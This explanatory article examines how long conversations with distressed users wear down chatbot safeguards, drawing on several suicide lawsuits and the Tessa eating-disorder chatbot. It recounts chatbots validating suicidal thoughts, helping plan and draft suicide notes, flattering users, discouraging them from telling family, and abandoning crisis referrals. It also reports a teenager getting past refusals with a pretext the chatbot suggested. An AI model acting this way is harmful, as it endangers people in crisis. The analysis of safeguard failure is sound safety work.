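# Unintentional jailbreaks: how users in distress steer chatbots past their safeguards

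## Chatbot safeguards and what counts as an unintentional jailbreak

An unintentional jailbreak is an exchange in which a chatbot gives a reply that its maker built it not to give, although the user wasn't trying to get one. The word "jailbreak" comes from computer security, where it means a deliberate effort to get round a system's restrictions. In the unintentional kind, a person in distress talks at length to ChatGPT, Claude or a companion chatbot (one that plays a friend, partner or character) about suicide, self-harm or eating. Eventually the chatbot may agree that things are hopeless, or help with something it would have refused a stranger who asked outright.

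In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) describe general-purpose chatbots as the default therapist for many people in crisis. They report that up to one in eight American adolescents turn to chatbots for such support. Human care is expensive and scarce, and many people feel ashamed to seek it, whereas a chatbot answers at any hour and seems not to judge. Chatbot companies have responded with safeguards, a term that covers anything they use to stop harmful replies. How an ordinary conversation can get past these safeguards depends on how the chatbot processes it.

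### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. It builds a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model calculates which tokens are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It keeps no memory of the user between messages, so with each new message the software sends it the company's hidden instructions, the conversation so far and the new message. The model's internal numbers were set during training and stay the same throughout the chat; only the input text changes.

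The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. When a conversation outgrows it, the software has to leave something out, usually by dropping the oldest messages or replacing them with a summary. Some products also add notes from the user's earlier chats.

The chatbot's replies therefore become part of its input. A turn is one user message or one chatbot reply, so a slightly too agreeable answer at turn 10 is part of the text that the model continues at turn 12. Just by talking about a bad month over two hundred turns, a distressed person unintentionally writes a large part of the model's instructions, which an attacker might work hard to do on purpose.

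### The layers of protection

Companies layer several safeguards, expecting one to catch what another misses. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes ChatGPT's safeguards as of August that year, the innermost of which is training. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to shift to supportive language when a user mentions wanting to hurt themselves. With GPT-5 it added "safe completions", a training method that teaches the model to give a partial or general answer where a detailed one could be dangerous. Trained behaviour draws on everything in the context window, so it can in principle connect the third message with the ninetieth. This also makes training the safeguard most exposed to the conversation's influence, because the text that should trigger caution also shapes the model's next reply.

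Chatbot companies run classifiers, smaller programs that sort text into categories, alongside the main model. OpenAI uses them to detect and block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stricter settings for minors and people who are not logged in. OpenAI conceded that some content had got through, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was. When describing these classifiers, the company did not specify how much of the conversation they process. This matters because a classifier that receives a single reply can recognise a dangerous instruction, but not a harmless-looking paragraph that is dangerous because of what the user wrote last week. Anthropic runs a classifier on active Claude.ai conversations to flag possible suicidal thoughts, as well as fiction about suicide or self-harm.

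OpenAI has also tried changing the model partway through a chat. In September 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch is temporary and happens "on a per-message basis" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A person may therefore get a reasoning model for one reply and the ordinary model for the next. Turley's statement does not specify how many earlier messages feed into each decision.

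ChatGPT refers users who express suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and an international directory elsewhere. OpenAI built these referrals into the model's behaviour, so they are only as reliable as the model. Anthropic's main crisis referral is a banner listing crisis services, which Claude.ai displays when the detection system picks up a risk. The banner can appear whatever the model writes, and it also covers users who are worried about somebody else.

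Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared models inside consumer apps with the same developers' models accessed directly through the API, without these outer layers. It found that, apart from their resource banners, the apps were not generally safer. If that holds, most of a user's protection in a conversation comes from the model's trained behaviour, which is the part that the conversation itself can influence.

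Human review is the outermost and slowest layer. In August 2025, OpenAI described it only for users planning to harm others, and said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. By May 2026, it had added an optional feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. OpenAI says that when automated monitoring detects a serious self-harm concern, a small trained team reviews the situation before the company notifies the contact. Reviewers can judge a whole conversation, which is an advantage over a filter on single messages. However, Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group responsible for millions of ChatGPT messages cannot keep up.

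All of this concerns a single chat. The model starts fresh in a new one, and in August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to carry a warning from one chat to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced a partial solution called the "safety summary". A specially trained model writes a short factual note about earlier signs of danger, which the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. These summaries currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not eating disorders.

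### Defining a jailbreak by its outcome

A jailbreak can be defined simply by its output, as an exchange in which a model gives a reply that its safeguards exist to prevent. This definition suits distressed users better than starting with the attacker's trick, as most people who study jailbreaks do, because there may be no trick. Deliberate and unintentional jailbreaks can produce the same harmful reply, word for word, but a jailbreak is deliberate if the user was trying to defeat the safeguards and unintentional if the reply resulted from ordinary messages sent without that aim.

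One problem with this definition is that it depends on what the company wanted to prevent. OpenAI's August 2025 post gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says enthusiastically that he can drive around the clock. ChatGPT at the time might not have recognised the danger, and might have encouraged him by showing curiosity. That would be a bad reply but hardly a jailbreak, because OpenAI had aimed its early protections at acute self-harm and had no safeguard against this. The company therefore partly decides what counts as a safeguard failure when it writes its policy. One can also reasonably object that "jailbreak" makes the user sound like a culprit. The term is worth keeping only if readers understand it as a description of the exchange and not a judgement of the person.

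A user can get past a chatbot's safeguards without doing much, as in this invented example. A man tells a chatbot that he has lost his job and sleeps badly. Over the next fortnight, in the same chat, he asks how to close a savings account, mentions that he has stopped answering his friends, and wonders whether his brother would look after the dog better than he does. One evening he writes that he feels calm for the first time in months and would like help with a warm letter thanking his sister for everything. The chatbot writes it. Any one of those messages could have come from someone moving abroad, but a counsellor who had followed the whole fortnight would have stopped to ask whether he was thinking of suicide.

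This case is plausible. OpenAI warns that a request that looks ordinary alone may mean something very different alongside earlier signs of distress. Transluce found that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide in its simulations, and that the few remaining cases of practical help with preparing for death tended to resemble this one, with the model helping with farewell notes.

### Failures that are easy to confuse

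Reports of chatbots and suicide tend to conflate three problems that need different remedies. Sometimes a safeguard fails at the first message. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) reproduces a test in which a user mentions losing a job and, in the same message, asks a factual question that hints at suicide. GPT-5 answered the literal question and missed the hint. This failure did not depend on a long conversation, so developers can find and fix errors like it with single-message tests.

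In other cases the safeguard fails only after the conversation has changed. The model may have begun well, with sympathy and a helpline number, and a long way further on given an answer that it would have refused at the start; OpenAI has admitted that this happens. Or, as with the letter to the sister, the danger may never have been in any one message. Either way the conversation did the work, and a fairly simple comparison can show it. Put the request in a new chat with its meaning spelled out, and see whether the model declines. If it declines there and complies in the old chat, the fault lies in what happened between the two. (Spelling out the meaning matters. A bare request for a thank-you letter ought to succeed in a new chat.)

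A safeguard can work as designed and still leave a person feeling worse, as when the model refuses to continue and shows a helpline number. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that some people avoid helplines because they fear being involuntarily committed to hospital, and that a chatbot may harm a person in crisis by cutting them off. Morrin makes a similar case from psychotherapy, where patients tend to do worse when treatment ends abruptly, but grants that this does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. Clinicians also do not always agree on what a good reply would be. When OpenAI had them grade replies in sensitive conversations, any two agreed between 71% and 77% of the time.

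Unintentional jailbreaks are a distinct problem in cases where the conversation has changed. Better recognition of single messages will not solve this problem. A better helpline will not solve it either, because the model may have stopped mentioning a helpline by the time the user needs one.

### Where the idea came from

People have suspected that long chatbot conversations are riskier than short ones since soon after modern chatbots appeared. In early 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose had a long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and its most troubling replies came late. Microsoft acknowledged that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone, and it limited session length for a time, as Morrin recounts. The limit was crude, but it did not require guessing what a user intended.

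For two years, the concern was mostly odd chatbot behaviour. It became a matter of life and death in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, and the company admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long interactions. By then, users were arguing that ordinary emotional conversation can stop a model's safety rules from working without the person noticing, and that companies that call this "misuse" are blaming the victim for a design flaw.

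None of these early reports included controlled data. Microsoft described what it had noticed in its own product, OpenAI acknowledged the problem with an example but no measurements, and users relied on their own observations. They may all have been right, but an account of one long conversation cannot separate the effect of its length from the effects of its subject or the person's worsening state. Morrin's paper, a viewpoint article, urges researchers to assess the course of a whole dialogue instead of its last reply, but its evidence also comes from public cases and other people's studies.

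Controlled studies have since begun to appear. In August 2026 Transluce published an evaluation of more than 50,000 simulated conversations, in which 157 simulated users (language models playing people in crisis) talked to 77 variants of models from eight developers. The same simulated user can repeat a conversation with another model, which allows comparisons that are impossible with real users. Newer models did far better than their predecessors with users in obvious crisis, but less well when the signs were less clear, as in role-play and creative writing about suicide.

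### How many people are at risk

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation, planning or intent. Ideation means thinking about suicide, whereas planning means preparing for it with a method or a time in mind.

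ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* based its headline figure on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. That number had grown to more than 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and to more than one billion in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published in September. OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer share. If the old one still held, it would now mean about 1.5 million people a week, but whether it does is very uncertain after a year of changes to the product and its users.

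If the 0.15% of users who show signs of planning send about as many messages as everyone else, they account for about 0.15% of all messages. Only 0.05% of messages contain any detectable sign, so OpenAI's own measuring system would detect nothing in at least two thirds of what these users write. A filter that checks one message at a time would have nothing to flag in most of their messages.

Both figures are uncertain. OpenAI warns that because these events are so rare, a small change in method can alter the result considerably, and that a system sensitive enough to be useful will also flag people who are in no danger. If 500 in a million messages carried a real sign, a detector that correctly classified 99% of messages both with and without one would find 495 of them. It would also flag nearly 10,000 others, so only about one alarm in 21 would be genuine. Definitions matter as much. In an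 analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, reported by the medical reference service epocrates, the share about mental health was 0.21% when analysts required a real person seeking help and 4.90% when they required only that the topic came up.

These numbers estimate how many people show signs of danger, not how many unintentional jailbreaks occur, and most people who show these signs may well get a decent reply. OpenAI says that by October 2025 it had cut the rate of replies falling short of its own standard in suicide and self-harm conversations by an estimated 65%. But it did not give the starting rate, so nobody outside the company can work out how many people received a reply that the safeguards should have stopped.

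## Suicide and self-harm cases and how their conversations developed

Outsiders cannot count the replies that safeguards should have stopped, but families have published parts of some conversations that went wrong or filed them in court. The people in the best-documented cases were between 14 and 40 years old and first used chatbots for homework, computer trouble, jokes or role-play. Accounts from lawsuits are allegations, and the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the excerpts.

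### Adam Raine

The most detailed record concerns Adam Raine, the Californian teenager whose parents sued OpenAI. According to Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint*, Adam used ChatGPT in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar, and soon also asked it about universities and the rules for teenage drivers. Late that autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and empty, and that his dog and his grandmother had died. The chatbot explained emotional numbness and invited him to say more. His parents allege that when he said the thought of suicide calmed him, it treated this as a common way of coping with anxiety.

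From January 2025 the replies became practical. His parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, that in March it recognised injuries from a suicide attempt in his photographs and continued the conversation, and that in April it helped him plan. Five days before his death it offered to draft his suicide note. In their last conversation, early on 11 April, it acknowledged what he was asking about and, in the same reply, answered technical questions about his preparations. His mother found him a few hours later.

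During these months, ChatGPT also repeatedly directed Adam to help. His father saw many helpline messages in the logs, mostly where Adam had asked for specific information about methods, according to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals to crisis services or trusted people. The Raines count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam. If both OpenAI's and the Raines' counts are right, ChatGPT made about one referral for every dozen times it mentioned suicide, and the referrals appeared alongside harmful replies in the same chats.

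By the Raines' account, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 messages for self-harm, with the weekly number rising from two or three in December to more than twenty in April. Only 181 of these scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%, so a filter set to act at 50% would have let 196 of the flagged messages through. Adam's last photograph scored zero. Each score applied to a single message or image, but the clearest sign of danger was the rise from week to week. The Raines allege that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations for such patterns, and that its systems never stopped any of Adam's.

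Some of the most damaging replies contained no instructions. Adam told ChatGPT that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where his family would find it and stop him. In written answers to the US Senate, his father, Matthew Raine (2025), said that ChatGPT urged Adam not to and presented the chat as the place where someone would finally understand him. Earlier, when Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, the chatbot had suggested that his brother knew only part of him. A classifier for dangerous information would probably flag neither reply.

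OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), its court filing cites Adam's statements to the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that in his last weeks he had repeatedly asked people for help and they had ignored him. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing disturbing and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using the product as the company had designed it. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Adam may have tried to tell people and failed, and ChatGPT may then have talked him out of trying again.

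Most of this looks like a safeguard failing after the conversation had changed, although the early reply about calming thoughts was already weak. Some exchanges are harder to classify. The Times reported that Adam learned to get past some refusals by giving a pretext that ChatGPT itself had suggested. Misaligned Mag's *Into the Chatbot Abyss* (2025), a commentary on the complaint, argues that he got round the safeguards inadvertently, by persisting with a subject that mattered enormously to him. Each description may be right about different messages, so it makes more sense to classify each exchange than to classify Adam as one type of user. In its legal argument that he circumvented its safeguards, OpenAI treats the whole history as one act.

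### Alice Carrier and Austin Gordon

Alice Carrier's conversations come closer to the pattern of a safeguard that worked and then stopped working. She was a web developer in Montreal who died in 2025 at 24, and her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), Alice began in 2023 by asking ChatGPT about faults in computers and games consoles. In 2024 she asked what to do about her suicidal thoughts and asked about suicide methods. ChatGPT told her to contact a crisis line or the emergency services.

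Over time Alice shared more, and ChatGPT's replies came to resemble those of a friend or therapist. Her mother alleges that it criticised Alice's partner, told Alice that her feelings were valid and encouraged her to keep chatting. After Alice disclosed a suicide attempt, ChatGPT suggested a crisis line again. She answered that such lines did not help, and the chatbot agreed. Towards the end, according to the lawsuit, ChatGPT accepted in one reply that her life might be over. Her mother says that Alice had mentioned suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times, yet OpenAI's systems never flagged the conversations for human review or ended them. An OpenAI spokesperson called the situation heartbreaking and said that the version of ChatGPT Alice used was no longer available and that the company had continued to strengthen its responses in such situations.

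Many people share her objection to crisis lines, and nothing in the report suggests that she was testing the chatbot's limits. If the lawsuit describes the exchange correctly, the safeguard produced a referral, she disagreed with it, and the model gave way, which is close to the simplest form an unintentional jailbreak can take.

The model also changed between 2023 and 2025. Alice's mother says the attachment deepened while OpenAI was updating ChatGPT to sound more human. Later replies may therefore differ from earlier ones because of the new model, the long conversation history or Alice's worsening state.

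The same difficulty affects the case of Austin Gordon, who died in October 2025 at the age of 40. *'Tell Everyone:' A Man Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT* (Cole, 2026) draws on the complaint that his mother, Stephanie Gray, filed in January 2026 and on interviews with his former partner, Megan Jones. Gordon began using ChatGPT in early 2023 for silly stories and trivia. On Valentine's Day 2024, he told the chatbot he loved it, to see what would happen, and it thanked him politely. When he wrote the same thing in 2025, it said it loved him too.

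Between those two dates OpenAI released GPT-4o, which users and the company soon found too sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered people at the expense of truth or safety. Gordon had also built up a history with the chatbot. By late 2024 the two had nicknames for each other, and it had more than once described itself as a kind of father to him. His mother blames the memory feature in particular, because it carried personal details from one chat into the next. Nobody can say how much of the striking difference between the two declarations came from the new model and how much from the accumulated history.

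In 2025 Gordon broke up with Jones and confided in ChatGPT about it. The chatbot advised him not to go back to her for now and told him he could always return to the chat. That reply would probably have passed any safety check, and the advice may have been sensible. But many such replies could have done harm together by making the chatbot the easiest place to take his grief. His mother alleges that in his last weeks the replies described death in comforting terms. OpenAI called the case very tragic and said it was reviewing the filing.

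Gordon died about two months after OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long interactions, and the month after it announced that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. If the complaint is accurate, those measures either were not applied to his conversations or did not work.

### Sophie Rottenberg

A person can also remain in danger when a chatbot's safeguards work roughly as their makers intended. Sophie Rottenberg, an American public health analyst, died in February 2025 at the age of 29. In *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, Chatterjee (2026) reports for NPR that Rottenberg confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave the other main account in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life*, an essay published in The New York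 Times in August 2025, after the family found the conversations.

Rottenberg had talked for months to ChatGPT, which played the role of a therapist called Harry. In the autumn of 2024 she wrote that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving but did not want to, because of what it would do to her family. The reply urged her to contact someone at once. Other replies recommended professional help and gave the usual advice about exercise, daylight and breathing. She told the chatbot that she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from her human therapist. According to Reiley, Rottenberg told her parents in December that she was suicidal but reassured them that they need not worry. She also asked the chatbot to help improve her suicide note so that it would hurt her family less.

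Reiley argues that ChatGPT made it easier for her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, to hide how ill she was, not that it killed her. A human therapist who heard the same things would have had to act on them. On that reading, the safeguards worked as designed for most of the conversation and still failed Rottenberg, because the model recommended help but no human learned of the danger. However, a chatbot trained to keep people safe should have declined to help with the note, since Rottenberg had stated her intention openly.

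Rottenberg's use of a therapist persona makes her case harder to classify, because it is uncertain whether she wrote Harry's instructions herself or pasted in a ready-made prompt. People share such prompts widely online, and one that told the model to handle everything itself could suppress referrals as effectively as an attack. A person who pastes one in usually wants a better listener and may not have thought about safeguards at all. If Rottenberg did this, her case is borderline, because her purpose was innocent but somebody else had designed the prompt to change the model's behaviour. The chatbot kept advising her to seek help, so the instructions, whatever they were, did not suppress that advice entirely.

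### Sewell Setzer and Mathias Habib

In two further cases, the conversation appeared to be about something other than the user's own life. Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old from Florida, began using the companion chatbot service Character.AI in April 2023. He spent much of his time there in a romantic role-play with a character from the television series *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in federal court in October 2024, and The New York Times published parts of his chats. Garcia says that he withdrew from his family within a few months and left his school's basketball team, and that his parents took him to a therapist.

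Setzer told the character about his suicidal thoughts. In one published exchange, it stayed in its role and urged him not to hurt himself. Garcia alleges that in another it treated his doubts as no reason to hold back. In February 2024, his parents took away his phone after trouble at school. He found it, wrote to the character one last time and died moments later. Within the story, his final messages could be read as a promise to visit, and the chatbot replied as if they were.

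By October 2024, Character.AI had introduced a pop-up that directs users to a suicide helpline when they use certain terms. The pop-up did not exist when Setzer died, so "jailbreak" is an awkward word for a conversation that had no such safeguard to get past. The company did have rules against promoting self-harm, and the reply that Garcia objects to most would count as a jailbreak of those rules. Setzer's last exchange is closer to the thank-you letter in the invented example, because its danger depended on earlier messages. A pop-up triggered by particular words might well not have appeared.

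The danger may have been even harder to recognise in the case of Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old in Lebanon whose father, Charbel Habib, sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), an American litigation group, say that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. They allege that over three months ChatGPT led him, without prompting, into philosophical discussions that persuaded him that life was suffering. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek philosophical term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in just three sessions.

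This account is the newest and least tested, and it comes entirely from the plaintiff's side. OpenAI trains its models to direct people to help when they express an intent to harm themselves, but if Mathias never expressed one, that training would not have applied. Teachers discuss the same philosophers with pupils of his age, so blocking the subject would be neither useful nor reasonable. Only the way the conversations developed over several weeks could have suggested a problem, and even a careful reader might have thought he was just a serious teenager.

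### How the cases compare

| Person and age at death | Time from first use to death | Referrals to help | Attempts to get round refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16 | 7 months by his parents' account, about 9 by OpenAI's | More than 100, by OpenAI's count | Some, using a pretext |
| Alice Carrier, 24 | About 2 years | At first, and again after an attempt | None reported |
| Austin Gordon, 40 | About 2½ years | Unclear | None reported |
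| Sophie Rottenberg, 29 | Some months with the therapist persona | Repeated advice to seek help | None known, apart from the persona |
| Sewell Setzer, 14 | About 10 months | No helpline pop-up at the time | None reported |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | About 3 months | Unclear | None reported |

Of the people whose referrals are known, Raine received the most, yet the practical help his parents allege is also the most explicit. An evaluation that checked only whether the chatbot mentioned a helpline would have scored his conversations well. Carrier's case suggests why a referral may achieve so little. She gave a reason for rejecting it, and the model had nothing else to offer. Raine said he had already turned to people and got nowhere, so the hundredth referral probably meant little to him.

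The cases don't divide neatly by length either. Habib's family describes a few conversations over three months, while Gordon used ChatGPT for years, at first harmlessly. The number of months is also a poor measure of exposure. Raine's parents say he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, and that he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, so his seven months of use may have included more conversation than another person's three years.

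The memory feature matters most in the Raine and Gordon cases. Raine's parents say that ChatGPT had stored his age and his description of it as his main lifeline. Gordon's mother says it used stored details to create intimacy. OpenAI was still working on a way to carry warnings between chats, so ChatGPT could remember details that made users feel known well before it could reliably remember that they were in danger. OpenAI probably didn't choose this deliberately. Remembering that somebody likes basketball is technically easy and mistakes rarely do harm, while storing a warning about suicide raises hard questions about privacy and error.

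Deliberate evasion is clear in only one of the six cases, and only in some of its exchanges. A safeguard that acted only on signs of manipulation would have had little to detect in the other five.

### Why the cases cannot settle cause or frequency

A transcript can show that a chatbot wrote a harmful reply, but not that the person would have lived without it. Suicide usually has several causes, and the people who confide most in a chatbot may be those who were already getting worse. Raine's parents say that his use rose after OpenAI loosened its rules on suicide conversations in February 2025, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The timing alone doesn't show whether the looser rules drew him in or he wrote more because his depression was deepening.

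Outsiders also can no longer try Carrier's requests in a new chat for comparison, because OpenAI has withdrawn the version she used. The comparison would show only whether the conversation had weakened the safeguard, not whether the reply changed what she did next.

OpenAI objected that the chats excerpted in the Raines' original complaint "require more context", according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*, a November 2025 news report. It supplied that context from Adam's logs, but under seal, as Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025) notes. The public therefore has the excerpts the family chose and OpenAI's summary of those it chose itself. The two sides also disagree about how long Adam used ChatGPT.

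Some of the similarity between the complaints is not independent confirmation. In November 2025 a different group of lawyers asked a court to combine seven of their clients' cases with the Raines'. Their petition lists the chatbot's design faults, including the memory feature and round-the-clock availability, in almost the same words as the Raines' complaint. The lawyers also stress that their cases involve the same version of the product. The lawsuits may therefore be much better evidence about GPT-4o than about chatbots in general.

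The known cases don't show how common these conversations are, because a case becomes public only if someone dies or is seriously harmed and relatives find the conversation and decide to publicize it. Reiley's family found theirs months later, and the Raines say that OpenAI's part would have stayed hidden if they hadn't searched Adam's devices. Many similar conversations must have gone unnoticed, along with an unknown number in which a chatbot persuaded someone to ring a friend, since families have no reason to sue over those. Chat logs that users give to researchers, as in a Stanford study, aren't selected by lawyers, but they still over-represent people who believe a chatbot harmed them.

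The number of lawsuits is weak evidence of how chatbots affect suicide risk. The World Health Organization counts more than 720,000 suicides a year, and about one person in eight worldwide now uses ChatGPT each week. If users died by suicide at the average rate, roughly 90,000 of those deaths would be among ChatGPT users even if the chatbot had no effect. Users aren't representative of the world population, so the true figure could be well above or below that. A few dozen lawsuits are compatible with a product that slightly lowers the risk of suicide and with one that raises it substantially.

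### The lawsuits as of December 2026

Most of the private cases against OpenAI are now grouped in San Francisco. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued by Judge Stephen Murphy and dated 3 February, coordinated twelve lawsuits from four California counties as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* so that one judge could manage them. They include the Raine case and the one that Gordon's mother brought. Several other plaintiffs are suing over psychological harm to themselves. OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and a bank that had brought one of the other suits opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over, which made OpenAI's separate request for a pause unnecessary.

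The plaintiffs argue mainly that ChatGPT is a defective product and that OpenAI failed to warn people about it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, lists four suits that also accuse OpenAI of breaking the California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, one of which alleges manslaughter as well. According to Kristie Carrier's lawyers, the coordinated proceeding included 18 suits over suicides or attempted suicides by June. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is now also a defendant.

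As well as disputing causation in the Raine case, OpenAI invokes Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. A fundamental question for all these suits is whether the law covers text written by a company's own model. Another is whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because product liability law generally does not cover services.

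The most useful ruling so far on that second question came from Setzer's case. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated Character.AI as a product for the claims about its design, and she declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She was deciding only whether the suit could continue, and her ruling does not bind California's courts. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

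State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, although each state filed in its own courts. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite encouragement of suicide among many other harms, and also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

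This approach may avoid the hardest problem in the families' cases, which is proving that a particular conversation caused a particular death. A state that alleges misleading safety claims has to prove what OpenAI said and what it knew, but probably doesn't have to prove that connection. The suits could also make internal test results public, which would show how often safeguards fail better than individual cases can.

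On the same day the eight states filed, Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more private suits in San Francisco, including Habib's. They expect these suits to join the coordinated cases. Besides damages, Carrier's mother wants a court order that would make ChatGPT end conversations about self-harm automatically and display warnings about its dangers. On 1 December, KQED reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

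## Eating-disorder chatbots and the advice they gave

The best-known eating-disorder case came two years before the Raine lawsuit and has little in common with it. The chatbot, Tessa, was a modest program that specialists had built to prevent eating disorders. Professionals trying it out exposed its problems in only a few messages.

### Tessa

Tessa delivered a course called Body Positive to women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as the thin ideal, media literacy, exercise and bingeing. Tessa was rule-based, meaning its designers wrote every reply in advance and the software only chose among them. In a trial, the course reduced at-risk women's worries about weight and shape and showed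 some promise of preventing new cases, according to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health*, a paper on a similar chatbot.

According to the AI Incident Database, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) had offered Tessa for free since February 2022. A company now called Cass ran it. That year Cass upgraded its systems and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could now compose replies that no specialist had written. In WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, says that NEDA's contract provided for the feature. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says that nobody told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. The version people were now using was different from the one tested in the trial.

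Complaints about Tessa began well before the scandal. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating-disorder charity, reported that Tessa had told her to choose healthy snacks over unhealthy ones, advice she regarded as diet culture. Rauws says this reply came from the script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the design team, says her team never wrote it. If Rauws is right, at least one of Tessa's bad answers did not come from generative AI.

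In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the line after more than 20 years and make more use of the chatbot Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its first reply included resources on healthy eating habits, and when she asked for more detail, it gave her weight-loss targets and a daily limit on food. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, told Tessa what her patients often tell her, that she hated her body and wanted help. According to KSHB, she too received problematic advice almost immediately.

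NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent in her screenshots. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot was due to replace the helpline's staff on 1 June. Thompson later said people had conflated two separate decisions and that NEDA had never meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection.

Nobody steered Tessa into giving this advice. Maxwell opened with a question any visitor might ask, then just asked for more. If the fixed script counts as Tessa's safeguard, Cass had removed it before either woman sent a message. Both women were specialists testing the program, so the case can't show how the advice affected a patient.

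Some developers have kept to scripted chatbots. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of a rule-based chatbot for people awaiting treatment (*The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*), and Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of another (*Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*). Users cannot make a scripted chatbot produce a new harmful reply, though the script itself can contain one.

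### ChatGPT and the invented teenagers

ChatGPT generates each reply anew, so its makers cannot read the answers in advance as Tessa's designers could. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts as three thirteen-year-olds. One was depressed, one was curious about alcohol and drugs, and one disliked her appearance and was fixated on losing weight. The researchers based these personas on studies of harm to vulnerable teenagers online, according to the group's summary, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025). They wrote 20 prompts for each persona and worked through them in a recorded chat of up to two hours, often also taking up ChatGPT's suggestions.

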